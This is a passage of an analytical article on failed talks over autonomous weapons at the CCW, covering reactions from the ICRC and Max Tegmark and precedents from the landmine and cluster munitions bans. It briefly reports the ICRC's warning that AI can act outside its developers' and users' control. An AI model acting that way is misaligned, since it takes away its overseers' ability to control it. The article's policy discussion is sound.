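The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but considered the number that had asked for one a strong signal. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the statement, it also urged states to hurry because there were signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users. Until then, that argument had belonged to the debate on advanced AI. The ICRC used it to support a narrow remedy, a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, and did not need to claim that humanity's survival was at stake.

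Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute reacted most angrily, calling the result an "empty agreement" and asking frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Although his institute exists to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, he based his argument on deaths he believes are happening now, saying that "Slaughterbots" were killing civilians and spreading to "bad actors". His claim goes further than the public evidence, since the UN has not confirmed the reported attacks. Activists cited by ABC News make the more modest claim that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts but not widely.

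Nakamitsu and her critics mostly differ over whether to compare the result with the 2023 mandate, which it improves on, or with what most states asked for, which it falls far short of. The critics have the stronger case on whether new binding law is needed, the question that has divided governments since 2013, because the conference postponed the answer and made it no harder for a single state to refuse.

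### A treaty without the main producers

States that want to negotiate outside the CCW can turn to the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as Canada did for landmines.

The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted the same text within a week by 154 votes to 3. But that text was finished and had US support, whereas states have only a set of elements on autonomous weapons, and the United States votes against them at the Assembly.

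The closest precedent for a separate conference is the ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Some of these don't explode at first and kill civilians later. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree on negotiating about cluster munitions. Norway immediately announced talks outside the convention, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin eighteen months later, in May 2008. Norway, Peru and the Holy See helped lead that effort, as did Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which are now among the seven states that asked for a protocol in Geneva. Those last four countries know how to write such a treaty and could, in principle, finish one before the expert group reports in 2028.

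Such a treaty can achieve a lot without the largest military powers. Members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half in the ban's first fifteen years, although they have risen since. Members of the cluster munitions ban have destroyed all the stocks they declared. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists a cluster munitions meeting in Laos, one of the countries that suffered most from these weapons, among that autumn's main disarmament events.

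A ban can also affect countries that never joined it. In 2016 Textron, the American company that made the CBU-105 bomb, said it would stop producing it and blamed a political climate in which export approvals were hard to get. Two years later in Geneva, the United States still cited the bomb as an example of autonomy with humanitarian benefits.

The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of this influence. Russia, which joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munitions ban, has used both kinds of weapon there on a large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines in 2024. Governments had been more willing to give up these weapons when they did not expect to be invaded. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 and was one of the five countries near Russia that moved to leave the landmine ban.

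Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. Many armies in the 1990s thought they could do without anti-personnel mines, whereas autonomy is becoming more useful to them. Public disapproval also depends on evidence, and a government outside the treaty could deny that its drones were autonomous. Allies of the United States would want permission to fight alongside American forces that use the weapons. The cluster munitions treaty solved this problem by allowing joint operations with non-members.

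日本時事新聞 objects that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its dangerous neighbours. This is a serious concern, but those countries also stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and Japan joined both. Its government evidently thought it could defend the country without those weapons. Whether it would think the same about autonomous drones depends on how much a treaty prohibits. A ban only on autonomous weapons that target people would still allow Japan to use autonomous interceptors and anti-ship weapons, which matter more to an island country.

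Some of the 98 states would probably not follow Austria out of the CCW. Egypt objects to treaties that governments write outside the UN, and the 42 countries Brazil spoke for in 2025 had offered to negotiate within the convention. How many states are willing to leave will depend partly on whether the March session looks serious.

The possibility that some states will leave to negotiate elsewhere may still help those that stay in the CCW. In 2006 the United States opposed CCW negotiations on cluster munitions. By June 2007, four months after Norway held the first meeting of a rival process, it supported them. The rival process had changed the American position after years of reports about maimed children had failed to. But the two processes could then obstruct each other. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions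 and allowed others. About 50 states rejected it because it was weaker than the ban they had already written, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule.
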